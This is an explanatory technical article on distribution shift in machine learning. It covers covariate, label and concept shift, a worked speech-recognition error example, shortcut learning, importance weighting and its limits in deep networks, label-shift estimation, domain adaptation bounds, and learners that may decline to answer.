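# Distribution shift: why machine learning systems fail in settings they were not trained for

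## What distribution shift is

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine learning system and the data it processes in use. Developers collect example inputs with their correct outputs, called labels, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. This procedure does not guarantee good outputs in settings the examples did not cover.

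*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists distribution shift as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning, and gives two examples. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does very badly on noisy speech, yet often assigns high confidence to its wrong transcripts. The paper gives no figures for this, but some of the researchers had seen it happen while training such systems. The second example is a hypothetical cleaning robot that learned to use harsh cleaning materials on factory floors and does a lot of damage with them in an office. If the office has pets, which the robot has never encountered, it may try to wash them with soap. In both examples, the system keeps doing what worked before and gives no sign that anything is wrong.

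### Distributions and risk

A distribution describes how likely each combination of input and correct output is in a given setting. For the recogniser, an input $x$ is a recording and the correct output $y$ is the words spoken. For the robot, $x$ might be a camera image of the floor and $y$ the right cleaning action. Amodei and colleagues write $p_0$ for the distribution in training and $p^*$ for the distribution in use. Distribution shift means that $p_0$ and $p^*$ differ.

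The risk of a model $f$ on a distribution $p$ is its expected loss there:

$$R_p(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

The loss $\ell$ is a penalty for each answer. If it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. The subscript $p$ identifies the distribution, which matters because the same model can have a different risk on each one. A model's error rate therefore means little unless the setting is specified.

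### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint probability of an input $x$ and its output $y$ can be factored in two ways: $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y|x)$ and $p(x,y) = p(y)\,p(x|y)$, where $p(y|x)$ is the probability of $y$ given $x$. The usual types of shift come from changing one factor in either product while holding the other fixed, as described in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025).

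| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | how often each input occurs, $p(x)$ | the correct output for an input, $p(y\|x)$ | virtual drift |
| Label shift | how often each output occurs, $p(y)$ | the inputs that go with an output, $p(x\|y)$ | prior probability shift |
| Concept shift | the correct output for an input, $p(y\|x)$ | how often each input occurs, $p(x)$ | concept drift, real drift |

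Moving a speech recogniser from a quiet room to a street causes covariate shift, because more recordings contain traffic noise but the correct transcript of any given recording stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives a visual example, a model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

An example of label shift is a spoken-command recogniser that is moved from a home to a warehouse. People say "stop" far more often there and "play" far less, but each word sounds the same as before. The shift causes errors when a recording is ambiguous, because the model then favours whichever command was common in training.

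Under concept shift, the correct output for the same input changes. A British client wants "colour" where the training transcripts had "color", although the audio is identical. Similarly, the robot needs one solvent for a stain in a factory and another for the same stain in an office. Whether this counts as concept shift depends on what the robot can perceive. It does if the input is a close-up of the stain. If the image also shows the carpet and desks, the input is new and the shift is covariate.

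Real shifts usually combine more than one type, and the terminology is not standardized. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, noted that authors used different names for the same concepts. Usage still varies. For example, *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution, while other works use it only for a change in $p(y|x)$.

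### Sudden and gradual shift

A shift can be sudden or gradual. It is sudden when a company installs its recogniser in a new factory or, in an example from *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), when a pandemic abruptly changes what consumers buy. In a gradual shift, the distribution moves in small steps over time. Old and new conditions may coexist while the new ones become more common, as when callers to a telephone service move from desk phones to mobiles in the street. Or a single condition may change continuously, as when a microphone slowly wears out or fraudsters move by degrees from stolen cards to virtual cards and bots. The intermediate steps may be too small to be statistically significant, which is one reason a model's performance can decline for months before anyone notices.

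### A worked example

Word error rate (WER) is a convenient measure of risk in speech recognition. It is the number of words a recogniser substitutes, deletes and inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a 13-word telephone utterance in which the recogniser made six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion, so the WER was 10/13, or 76.9%. Because insertions count, WER can exceed 100%.

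The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the energy of the speech relative to that of the background sound, in decibels. The scale is logarithmic, so the two are equal at 0 dB, and the speech has ten times the energy of the background at 10 dB and a hundred times at 20 dB.

Now suppose a recogniser has a WER of 4% in quiet and 40% in noise. The figures are invented, but large gaps between settings are normal: for leading systems around 2023–24, Jurafsky and Martin list 1.4% on clean audiobooks and 25.5% on dinner parties with distant microphones (diners also speak less carefully than people reading aloud). The developer's test set has 95% of its words in quiet and 5% in noise, the same mix as the training data. Its WER is

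0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 40% = 5.8%.

A customer then installs the recogniser at a site where 60% of the words come with noise:

0.40 × 4% + 0.60 × 40% = 25.6%.

The error rate is more than four times as high, although the model and its WER within each condition are unchanged. The 5.8% correctly measured risk on $p_0$, but reading it as a forecast for the site was a mistake.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) writes a change of this sort as a sum of two parts. Let $r_0(x)$ be the model's expected loss on inputs of kind $x$ under the old relation between input and output, and $r^*(x)$ its expected loss under the new one. Then

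$$R_{p^*} - R_{p_0} = \sum_x [p^*(x) - p_0(x)]\,r_0(x) + \sum_x p^*(x)\,[r^*(x) - r_0(x)]$$

The left-hand sum is the part of the rise caused by different inputs, and the right-hand sum is the part caused by a changed relation between inputs and outputs. Here the left-hand sum is (0.40 − 0.95) × 4 + (0.60 − 0.05) × 40 = 19.8 percentage points, which is the whole rise, and the right-hand sum is zero. If the customer also wanted British spelling, the right-hand sum would be above zero.

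### Three sources of failure

A model does badly on some inputs, such as the noisy speech with its 40% WER, partly because they were too rare in training for it to learn them. Training reduces the average loss on $p_0$, and rare inputs hardly affect that average. In the example, halving the WER in noise from 40% to 20% would lower the developer's figure by only one point, from 5.8% to 4.8%, but would lower the noisy site's by 12 points. An input that never occurs in training, like the robot's first pet, has no influence on the model. Jurafsky and Martin similarly note that children and speakers of regional dialects can be quite difficult for a system that learned only from adults or from standard dialects.

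Another source of failure is the shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in other settings. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell stars from moons on images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images of the same kind. When the stars and moons swapped positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned position and ignored shape. An ordinary test set cannot reveal this problem because it is a random portion of the same data as the training set, so position predicts shape in every image.

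Speech data contain shortcuts too. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2021) examined detectors of synthetic speech and the standard dataset used for them, in which genuine recordings tended to have much longer silences at either end than fake ones. A small network given only the length of each recording's opening silence reached an equal error rate of 15.1%. (That is the error rate at the threshold where a detector passes fakes as often as it rejects genuine speech; guessing gives 50%.) A stronger network given the full audio had an error rate of 7.35%, which rose to 35.32% when the researchers trimmed the silences from the test recordings. Some of the rise could be because trimmed recordings were unfamiliar to the network. But when the researchers trimmed the training recordings as well, the same type of network still had an error rate of about 27%,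 so much of its apparent skill had depended on the silence.

Large-scale pretraining has not removed the problem. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) took π0, a robot-control model pretrained on large robot datasets, and trained it further on two sets of demonstrations with a real arm. Each set paired one camera viewpoint with one object and one instruction. When the researchers gave an instruction from one set under the viewpoint of the other, the arm tended to perform the task paired with that viewpoint in training. It succeeded in only 20% of trials. Success rose to 75% after they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, so that the viewpoint alone no longer identified the task. The experiment was small, with one arm and two cameras, but it shows that a model can fail when every element of the scene is familiar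 and only the combination is new.

The remaining source is a changed relation between input and output. The model may have learned $p_0$ perfectly, and more data from $p_0$ will not help. The remedy is to collect new labels or to give the model an input that distinguishes the two settings, such as a wider view for the cleaning robot. This change is also hard to spot because the inputs can look the same as before. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* notes that detecting it typically requires labelled data.

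Identifying the source of an accuracy loss can prevent wasted effort. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained a model to predict employment from demographic data in West Virginia. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. Their method compares the two states on the kinds of people common in both, then divides the loss of accuracy between a larger share of familiar but difficult cases, a changed relation between demographics and employment, and cases that were rare or absent in West Virginia. Reweighting the old data may be enough for the familiar cases, but the rare or absent ones require a new survey. The method does not measure the effect of shortcuts separately, and it needs some labels from the new setting.

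### Two goals, and few labels

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) sets two goals for a model under shift. The model should often perform well on $p^*$, and it should recognise when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person for help. A model can meet the second goal even when it can't meet the first. For example, a speech recogniser can't transcribe speech that machinery has drowned out completely, but it can still mark the transcript as doubtful. The paper argues that such warnings matter because a wrong diagnosis made with high confidence never reaches a human reviewer, and because an automatic safety check that relies on a learned model can itself fail silently.

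A useful warning depends on calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it as

$$P(\text{answer is correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

so that among 100 answers with 80% confidence, 80 should be right. This probability, like risk, belongs to a particular distribution. Suppose the recogniser in the worked example attaches 96% confidence to every word, and treat WER as the share of words it gets wrong. On the developer's test set 94.2% of the words are right, and the confidence looks nearly honest. At the noisy site 74.4% are right, and the stated confidence is still 96%.

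The customer at that site will probably not know any of this. Developers usually have plenty of labelled data from $p_0$ and little or none from $p^*$. Recordings accumulate automatically while the recogniser is running, but somebody must transcribe them to compute a WER. For the robot, somebody must judge what the right action would have been. Often the developer does not know the new setting in advance. Unlabelled inputs still provide some information. If the error rates of 4% and 40% still hold, a customer could calculate the 25.6% without transcripts by measuring how much of the speech is noisy. Importance weighting, which gives training examples more weight when they resemble the new setting, builds on the same idea.

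Amodei and colleagues group the responses to shift by how much they assume. Fully specified models rely on a well-specified model family, meaning a set of candidate models that contains the true relation between inputs and outputs. Partially specified models make assumptions about only some features of the distribution. Multi-distribution training fits one model to data from many settings in the hope that it will work in a new one. A developer who knows the new setting in advance and can get data from it can also train or fine-tune a specialised model for that setting alone.

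## Theory: correcting for shift with a fully specified model

Suppose a developer knows how common each kind of input is in the training setting and at a new site, and assumes that the two differ only by covariate shift. Labelled data from the training setting are then enough to estimate the error rate at the new site. The method, called importance weighting, weights each labelled example by how common its kind of input is at the new site relative to the training setting.

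### Importance weighting

Let $r(x)$ be the model's expected loss on input $x$. Under covariate shift it is the same in both settings, so

$$R_{p^*}(f) = \sum_x p^*(x)\,r(x) = \sum_x p_0(x)\,\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}\,r(x) = \mathbb{E}_{p_0}[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

The middle step only multiplies and divides by $p_0(x)$. The result is an average over the old distribution, which the developer can estimate by multiplying the loss on each labelled example by its weight $w(x)$ and taking the mean. To train for the new site, the developer chooses the model that minimises this weighted average instead of the unweighted one. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, worked out when such weights are the best choice.

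Take a recogniser whose training data are 90% quiet and 10% noisy recordings, and a site where 30% are quiet and 70% noisy. A quiet recording gets the weight 0.30/0.90 = 1/3 and a noisy one 0.70/0.10 = 7. With error rates of 4% in quiet and 40% in noise, as in the earlier example, the plain average over the training distribution is 7.6%. The weighted average is

0.9 × 1/3 × 4% + 0.1 × 7 × 40% = 29.2%,

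which is the error rate at the site.

The correction costs precision. Among 1,000 training recordings about 100 are noisy, and those 100 carry 70% of the total weight. One odd noisy recording moves the average as much as 21 odd quiet ones. A common rule of thumb divides the number of examples by the mean squared weight, here 0.9 × (1/3)² + 0.1 × 7² = 5. By that rule the 1,000 recordings carry about as much information as 200 from the site itself. The price rises steeply as noisy recordings become rarer in training:

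| Noisy share of training data | Weight of a noisy recording | Mean squared weight | 1,000 recordings are worth about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.16 | 860 |
| 10% | 7 | 5 | 200 |
| 1% | 70 | 49 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 700 | 490 | 2 |
| 0% | undefined | undefined | nothing, as regards noise |

In the bottom row, every training recording is quiet, so calculating the weight for noisy recordings would require dividing by zero. The quiet recordings all have equal weight, and the estimate (with weights rescaled to average 1) is 4%, but the true value is 29.2%. Importance weighting therefore requires that every kind of input at the site also occur in training. The distribution in the 0.1% row meets this condition, but more than a third of samples of 1,000 recordings drawn from it contain no noisy recordings and so also give an estimate of 4%.

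Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, proved that the mean squared weight governs how well the method works. They write it $d_2$ and derive it from the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The variance of the weights is $d_2 - 1$, which is 4 in the example. For a model fixed in advance, a loss between 0 and 1, $n$ examples and weights no larger than $M$, they showed that with probability at least $1-\delta$

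$$R_{p^*}(f) \le \hat{R}_w(f) + \frac{2M\log(1/\delta)}{3n} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,d_2\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\hat{R}_w(f)$ is the weighted average loss on the examples. With $n$ = 1,000, $M$ = 7, $d_2$ = 5 and $\delta$ = 0.05, the last two terms add up to about 19 percentage points. For 1,000 recordings from the site itself, which need no weights, they add up to about 8. A matching lower bound, of order $\sqrt{(d_2-1)/n}$, rules out a cleverer analysis that would make the dependence on $d_2$ go away.

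With continuous inputs, the weights often have no upper limit, and their variance can be infinite (Metelli, Russo and Restelli, 2025). Cortes and colleagues showed that when the inputs follow bell curves, the variance is finite only if the training inputs are spread at least about 71% as widely as the inputs in use. In their simulations, learning succeeded fairly quickly at 75%, but at 30% the error stayed close to 50%, no better than guessing, even with 5,000 training points. Practitioners often cap the largest weights, but capping the top 1% made the results worse in these simulations, because the large weights were correct and learning depended on them. Averaging the weights within groups of similar size worked better than using raw or capped weights.

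All of this assumes the weights are known. A developer usually has to estimate them from unlabelled recordings, which introduces further error.

### Why a well-specified family needs no weights

Weights affect which model fits best only when no single model in the family is best for all inputs. Suppose the true relation is $y = x^2$ and the family contains only straight lines. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the line with the smallest squared error is $y = x - 1/6$. For inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2, it is $y = 3x - 13/6$. No line is best on both ranges, so the weights determine which range the fitted line matches more closely. If the family also allows a squared term, it contains $y = x^2$, which is the best fit on both ranges whatever the weights are.

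Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, a set of course slides, gives the general argument. Let the loss be the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct output, and let $\theta^*$ be the parameter of the true relation. For every input $x$ and every other parameter $\theta$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\log p_{\theta^*}(Y|x)] - \mathbb{E}[\log p_\theta(Y|x)] = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\theta^*}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|x)) \ge 0$$

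where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference that is never negative. The true parameter thus has the lowest expected loss at each input separately, so it also has the lowest average however often each input occurs.

Shimodaira's large-sample results also depend on whether the model family contains the truth. If it does, equal weights are best, because unequal weights discard information without any benefit (800 recordings' worth in the example above). If it does not, the best weights are the ratios $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$. With a moderate amount of data, the best choice lies between the two.

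But these results concern the best model in the family, and a developer has only the model that a finite sample picks out. Suppose $y = \theta x$ plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the developer estimates $\theta$ from $n$ examples. The extra squared error in use, beyond the noise itself, is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} \cdot \frac{\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[x^2]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[x^2]}$$

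If the inputs in use are ten times as large as those in training, the ratio on the right is 100, and 1,000 examples are worth only ten. This happens even though the family is perfectly specified, because the training data provide little information about the region where the model is used.

A very expressive family, such as a large neural network, is more likely to contain the true model. But it also contains many other models that fit the training data equally well and make different predictions on other inputs. If the cleaning robot has never met a pet, a rule to wash pets with soap and a rule to leave them alone both fit every training example. Enlarging the family therefore makes the assumption of correct specification more plausible but less useful, because more models remain consistent with the training data.

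### Importance weights in large neural networks

Large networks can usually fit every training example, which removes the compromise that weights are supposed to settle. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested the consequences. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 small photographs, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weightings were indistinguishable from no weighting at all. On average 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image. Among networks with identical weights and different random starting points, the figure was 78%. (The two are not strictly comparable, because each of the 17 models was a majority vote over nine training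 runs.)

This may be the harmless, well-specified case, since a photograph shows a cat or a dog and the network can represent the difference. Byrd and Lipton tried to rule this out by flipping 5% of the training labels, so that the classes were no longer cleanly separable in principle. The network memorised the flipped labels, and the importance weights still made little difference.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explained this formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, and Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) restated the core of the explanation for linear classifiers in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*. When some boundary separates the classes perfectly, standard training gradually approaches the boundary with the widest margin, which is the gap between the boundary and the nearest examples. Giving an example a weight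 of 3 is equivalent to including it three times, and extra copies do not change the margin, so weighting does not change which boundary training approaches.

In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) extended the negative result to methods that adjust the weights during training. These include most forms of distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst distribution within some distance of the training distribution. Zhai and colleagues proved that, for linear models and very wide networks, all such methods produce nearly the same model as ordinary training. Penalising large parameters changes this only if the penalty is strong enough to significantly worsen the fit to the training data. Byrd and Lipton had found that such a penalty restored part of the weights' effect, but its strength then determined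 how much the weights counted, and nobody had a principle for choosing that strength.

Other researchers have since found ways to restore the weights' effect. Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the usual loss function, cross-entropy, which falls off exponentially with an example's distance from the boundary, so the nearest examples dominate whatever their weights. They replaced it with a loss that falls off more slowly, as a power of the distance, and gained up to 9% in test accuracy over weighted cross-entropy on image data. With the new loss, the ratio $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$ was no longer the right weight, and its cube gave better results in the case they analysed.

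Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, looked at a cheaper procedure in which developers retrain only the last layer of a large network. Weights do work there, but they need to be stronger than the textbook value. Let $\pi$ be the share of the rarer of two classes and $\delta$ the number of features entering the last layer divided by the number of examples. In their model, the weight that gives both classes the same error is

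$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi - \delta}$$

With $\pi$ = 0.2 and five examples per feature ($\delta$ = 0.2), the weight that makes the errors equal is 7, whereas the usual ratio of class frequencies gives 4. If $\delta$ exceeds $2\pi$, no weight makes the errors equal.

Stopping training early also helps. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of two others. Without weights, the network could distinguish the common digits by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it learned all four at similar speeds and had made balanced progress by step 70. In their mathematical model of training, the weighted and unweighted versions eventually reach the same result. Many practical systems stop training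 before that point. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT, the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, while three or four passes were customary.

This does not affect the other use of importance weighting, which is to estimate a finished model's risk on held-out examples. The 29.2% in the example is a valid estimate regardless of how the recogniser was trained, provided the covariate shift assumption holds.

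### Correcting for label shift

Under label shift, the weights are $w(y) = p^*(y)/p_0(y)$, and the difficulty is that nobody has observed $p^*(y)$. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, recover the weights from the mistakes of an existing classifier. Let $C_{ij}$ be the share of labelled examples in the old setting for which the classifier answers $i$ and the truth is $j$. This table is the confusion matrix. Let $\mu_i$ be the share of unlabelled inputs in the new setting for which the classifier answers $i$. Because the inputs that go with each label are the same as before, the classifier confuses the labels at the same rates, and so

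$$\mu_i = \sum_j C_{ij}\,w_j, \qquad \text{or} \qquad w = C^{-1}\mu$$

Suppose the spoken-command recogniser moves from a home, where half the commands are "stop" and half are "play", to a warehouse. It gets each command right 80% of the time. In the warehouse it reports "stop" for 74% of recordings. If $s$ is the true share of "stop", then 0.8$s$ + 0.2(1 − $s$) = 0.74, so $s$ = 0.9. The weights are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for "stop" and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for "play".

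The method works with biased or badly calibrated classifiers as long as the matrix has an inverse, but a less accurate classifier makes the estimate more sensitive to errors. In the example, an error of 3 points in the 74% becomes 5 points in $s$. With a recogniser that is right only 55% of the time, the same error would become 30 points. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) treats the counts behind $C$ and $\mu$ as random draws and computes a confidence region for the weights, so that a developer can see how uncertain they are.

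Correct weights can also have unwelcome effects. If 90% of commands are "stop" and the recogniser is this unreliable, answering "stop" every time produces the fewest errors. This halves the error rate, from 20% to 10%, but the machine never plays anything.

The main alternative to the confusion matrix approach is maximum likelihood. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes these as the two leading methods that work with an already trained classifier. The maximum likelihood procedure starts from the old label frequencies, computes the probability of each label for every new input, averages these probabilities to get new frequencies, and repeats until the frequencies stabilize. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) explains that this procedure treats the classifier's predicted probabilities as if they were the true ones.

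This is a general weakness of generative models, which model how the inputs arise from each output, $p(x|y)$. Suppose the recogniser has two microphones that always pick up the same cue, but its model treats their signals as independent. When it hears the cue at home, it assigns 94% probability to "stop" but is right only 80% of the time. The maximum likelihood procedure then estimates 77% "stop" in the warehouse, where the true figure is 90%, and more recordings will not improve the estimate. The confusion matrix gives 90% even with the same faulty model, because it uses the recogniser's measured error rates.

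Fitting a generative model to unlabelled data alone can give worse results. Two bell curves may fit the pitch of the recordings extremely well but separate low voices from high ones instead of "stop" commands from "play" commands.

### A bound for arbitrary shifts

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, do not assume that the shift is of any particular type. For a family of classifiers $\mathcal{H}$ and any classifier $f$ in it, their bound is

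$$R_{p^*}(f) \le R_{p_0}(f) + D + \lambda$$

The first term is the error rate on the training distribution, which the developer can measure. The second term, $D$, is a distance between the two sets of inputs. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$, between how often the pair disagrees in the old setting and how often it disagrees in the new one. It does not depend on labels. The third term, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of error rates in the two settings that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ achieves. It is small if one classifier can do well in both settings and, unlike $D$, it depends on labels from the new setting.

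To prove the bound, let $g$ be the classifier that achieves $\lambda$. At the site, the error rate of $f$ is at most the error rate of $g$ plus the rate at which $f$ and $g$ disagree. Their disagreement rate at the site is at most $D$ higher than in training. In training, they disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

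The bound is often too loose to be useful in practice. In the example with 10% noise in training and 70% at the site, a flexible family contains two classifiers that differ exactly on the noisy recordings, so $D$ is 60 percentage points. If $\lambda$ is 6 points, the bound is 7.6 + 60 + 6 = 73.6%, while the true error rate is 29.2%. A smaller family would reduce $D$ but probably increase $\lambda$.

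Computing $D$ is another obstacle. According to Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, a moderate number of unlabelled examples is enough to estimate it, but all known algorithms take exponential time even for simple families such as decision trees. Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use a substitute that is easier to compute, which multiplies how far the inputs have moved by how sensitive the model's loss is to small changes in its input. They apply it to the related problem of whether a model retrained on new data will do worse in the old setting. On synthetic and image data, a score based on the size of the shift and the disagreement between the original and retrained models closely tracked the actual change in risk. But their bound assumes covariate shift and holds only if the estimated sensitivity is not too low.

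Two small examples show that a better theorem could not drop either $D$ or $\lambda$, at least when the learner has no labels from the new setting. In the first, $\lambda$ is zero and $D$ is large. The robot has labelled images of factories and unlabelled images of an office full of pets. Soap is right for these pets in one possible world and wrong in another. Covariate shift holds in both worlds, and in each world some classifier in the family makes no errors in either setting. But the robot's data are identical in the two worlds, so whatever rule it learns for pets fails in one of them.

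In the second example, $D$ is zero and $\lambda$ is not. The recordings at the new site are just like those in training, but the client may want either American or British spelling. Let $q$ be the share of words that the two spell differently. If the client wants British spelling, $\lambda$ equals $q$, because a recogniser that spells such a word correctly in one setting misspells it in the other. The data again look the same either way, so a recogniser that suits an American client gets a share $q$ of the words wrong for a British one. Klivans and colleagues proved more generally that error proportional to $\lambda$ is unavoidable, even for a learner that may decline to answer.

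### The assumption that nobody can check

The spelling example also illustrates the main objection to importance weighting. Unlabelled recordings from a site can be used to estimate $p^*(x)$ but not $p^*(y|x)$, so they cannot confirm covariate shift, however many are collected. If the relation between inputs and outputs has changed, the weighted estimate in the first example is still 29.2%, and more recordings make it more precise but no more accurate. This is a bad property for a safety check, because the estimate looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

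Label shift is a little easier to check, because it restricts what the new inputs can look like. If the assumption holds in the warehouse, the recogniser will report "stop" for between 20% and 80% of recordings, whatever people say there. A rate of 90% would rule the assumption out, but a rate within the range wouldn't confirm it, because other kinds of shift can produce the same rate.

Knowledge of the mechanism sometimes supports the covariate shift assumption. A lorry driving past does not change what a speaker said, so the assumption is plausible for background noise. It is less plausible for a model that predicts employment from demographic data, since the same person may face a different labour market in another state. Causal and moment methods are designed to need assumptions about only part of the distribution.

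The simplest defence is to label some data from the site. If people transcribe 200 recordings there and find an error in about 29% of them, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. This estimate is about as precise as one from 1,000 weighted training recordings, and it does not assume covariate shift or correct weights. Importance weighting is therefore most useful when labels from the new setting are expensive, slow to arrive or impossible to get before the system goes into use.

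### Learners that can decline

Klivans and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by letting the learner refuse. In testable learning with distribution shift, the learner receives labelled examples from $p_0$ and unlabelled inputs from $p^*$. It then either rejects or accepts and outputs a classifier. The definition has two conditions, each of which must hold with high probability:

- Soundness: if the learner accepts, its classifier has an error rate of at most $\epsilon$ on $p^*$.
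- Completeness: if the inputs in use have the same distribution as those in training, the learner accepts.

Soundness places no restriction on how the inputs may have shifted. Completeness is there to exclude the useless learner that always rejects.

One way to build such a learner is to compare moments, which are averages of the features, of their squares, of their products and so on up to some degree. If the moments of the new inputs differ noticeably from those of the training distribution, the learner rejects. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training data and uses the sign of the polynomial as its answer. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments. If the moments match, two polynomials that nearly agree in training also nearly agree in use. The guarantee covers functions that lie between two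 polynomials which are close together on average, and these include small decision trees and intersections of a few halfspaces. (A halfspace is a classifier that splits the inputs with a single flat boundary.)

Another method tolerates much larger shifts. If the true classifier is a halfspace whose boundary passes through the origin, enough training data determine the boundary almost exactly, leaving only a thin wedge of inputs whose labels are uncertain. The learner counts how many new inputs fall into the wedge. If few do, it can accept the new inputs, however much they differ from the training data in other respects.

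Certifying a classifier can be much harder than learning one. Klivans and colleagues give the example of convex sets, where the classifier answers "yes" inside a convex region and "no" outside. With $d$ features and a fixed accuracy, ordinary learning takes time that grows roughly as $2^{\sqrt{d}}$, whereas any learner that meets the two conditions needs time that grows as $2^{d}$, up to constants in the exponents. A related approach, PQ learning, makes the decision separately for each region of inputs, so a recogniser could transcribe the clear recordings and decline the rest. That would be more useful in practice, but it is at least as hard computationally, and the known methods depend on subroutines that researchers believe are slow even for very simple families of classifiers.

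The guarantees rest on assumptions. In the basic version, one function from the family must give the correct output in both settings, so the family must be well specified and there must be no concept shift. A more general version drops this requirement, but its error bound grows in proportion to $\lambda$, which the learner cannot measure. A client who wants British spelling would send recordings just like those in training, and the learner would have to accept them even though the correct outputs differ. The 2023 results also require training inputs from a known and convenient distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction, and recordings of speech do not follow one. The learner is also guaranteed to accept only when the inputs have not shifted at all. At a site where 70% of the recordings are noisy, it may decline even though its classifier would have done well there.

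## Theory: assuming only part of the distribution

Linear regression needs only a partially specified model, one that leaves much of the distribution open. Suppose the developer of the cleaning robot wants to predict how many minutes a floor will take, $y$, from its area, $x$:

$$y = w^*x + v, \qquad \mathbb{E}[v \mid x] = 0$$

The noise $v$ stands for everything other than area that affects the time. The only assumption about $v$ is that it averages zero among floors of any given size. It can be skewed or vary more for large floors, and the areas can follow any distribution.

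This is enough to find $w^*$. Multiplying the equation by $x$ and averaging gives $\mathbb{E}[xy] = w^*\,\mathbb{E}[x^2] + \mathbb{E}[xv]$. The last term is zero, so

$$w^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[xy]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[x^2]}$$

Now the robot moves from small offices to large halls. If the assumption also holds there, with the same $w^*$, then the squared error of any coefficient $w$ in the halls is

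$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[(y - wx)^2] = \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[v^2] + (w^* - w)^2\,\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[x^2]$$

The first term does not depend on $w$, and the second is zero only when $w = w^*$. So the coefficient from the offices is still the best one, although the predictions may be less accurate if the noise is larger in halls.

The noise must average zero at every $x$, which is a stronger condition than averaging zero overall and having no correlation with $x$. Fitting a line by least squares always leaves residuals (true values minus predictions) that meet the weaker condition in the training data. In the earlier example of a line fitted to $y = x^2$ between 0 and 1, the residual is $x^2 - x + 1/6$. It meets the weaker condition but does not average zero at each separate $x$, and between 1 and 2 the line is too low by 1 on average. The developer can partly check for this by testing whether the residuals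 are correlated with $x^2$. They are in this example, but noise that averages zero at every $x$ would not be. This check covers only the range of the training data, so it cannot detect a curve that begins with rooms larger than any office.

### Moments and instruments

The calculation of $w^*$ is an example of the method of moments. The developer writes down averages that must be zero if the assumptions are true, sets the same averages over the data to zero, and solves for the unknown parameters. The confusion matrix equation for label shift, $\mu = Cw$, also uses only averages. Maximum likelihood, by contrast, requires the probability of every output.

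The method can also help when $\mathbb{E}[v \mid x] = 0$ is false. Suppose the robot uses more detergent on dirtier floors, and dirt also makes cleaning slower. A developer who doesn't measure dirt will overestimate how much time the detergent itself adds. One solution is to use an instrumental variable, which affects the input, is unrelated to the hidden cause, and affects the output only through the input. Here it could be a dispenser setting that the developer chooses by tossing a coin.

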